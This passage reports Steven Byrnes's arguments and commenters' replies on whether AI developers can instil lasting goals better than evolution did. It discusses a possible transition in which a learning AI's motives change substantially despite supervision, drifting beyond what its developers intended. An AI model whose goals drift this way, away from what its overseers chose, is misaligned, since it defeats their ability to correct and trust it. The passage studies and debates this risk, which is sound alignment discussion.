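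Developers might also do better than Ev because they can inspect a network's internal workings, supervise it and try to make it pursue a particular concept, whereas Ev could give humans only crude drives. One commenter on Byrnes's post stressed that a language model gets much more detailed instructions, since its training data includes court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt. Another argued that goals expressed in learned concepts should generalise better than goals based on simple sensations such as sweetness. On this view, human drives generalised badly to ice cream because a taste receptor can't represent health.

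Byrnes replied to the first commenter that nobody can test these advantages on models that have not gone through the turn. The commenter also expected capabilities to grow gradually, which would let developers correct each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes doesn't think the transition has to be sudden. Humans took 100,000 years to go from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. He expects the AI transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but expects people to waste that time.

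He leans towards pessimism overall, and in June 2025 he published another post on the subject, *Technical alignment is hard*. His view should lose support if a system ran the loop for a long time without supervision, found options its developers had never imagined, and still chose among them as they would have wished. Evidence against the optimists would include a system whose motives changed substantially even though people had reviewed every step.

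Byrnes mentions another option, which he calls a cop-out: developers could give an AI social and moral drives like those of humans and accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. Parents do something similar, since they can't predict what the next generation will value and mostly trust it with the future anyway. Byrnes doesn't think current training methods produce such an AI by default. Developers who chose this option would have to judge the AI's alignment by how it arrived at its values, because they would have no fixed objective to compare those values with.
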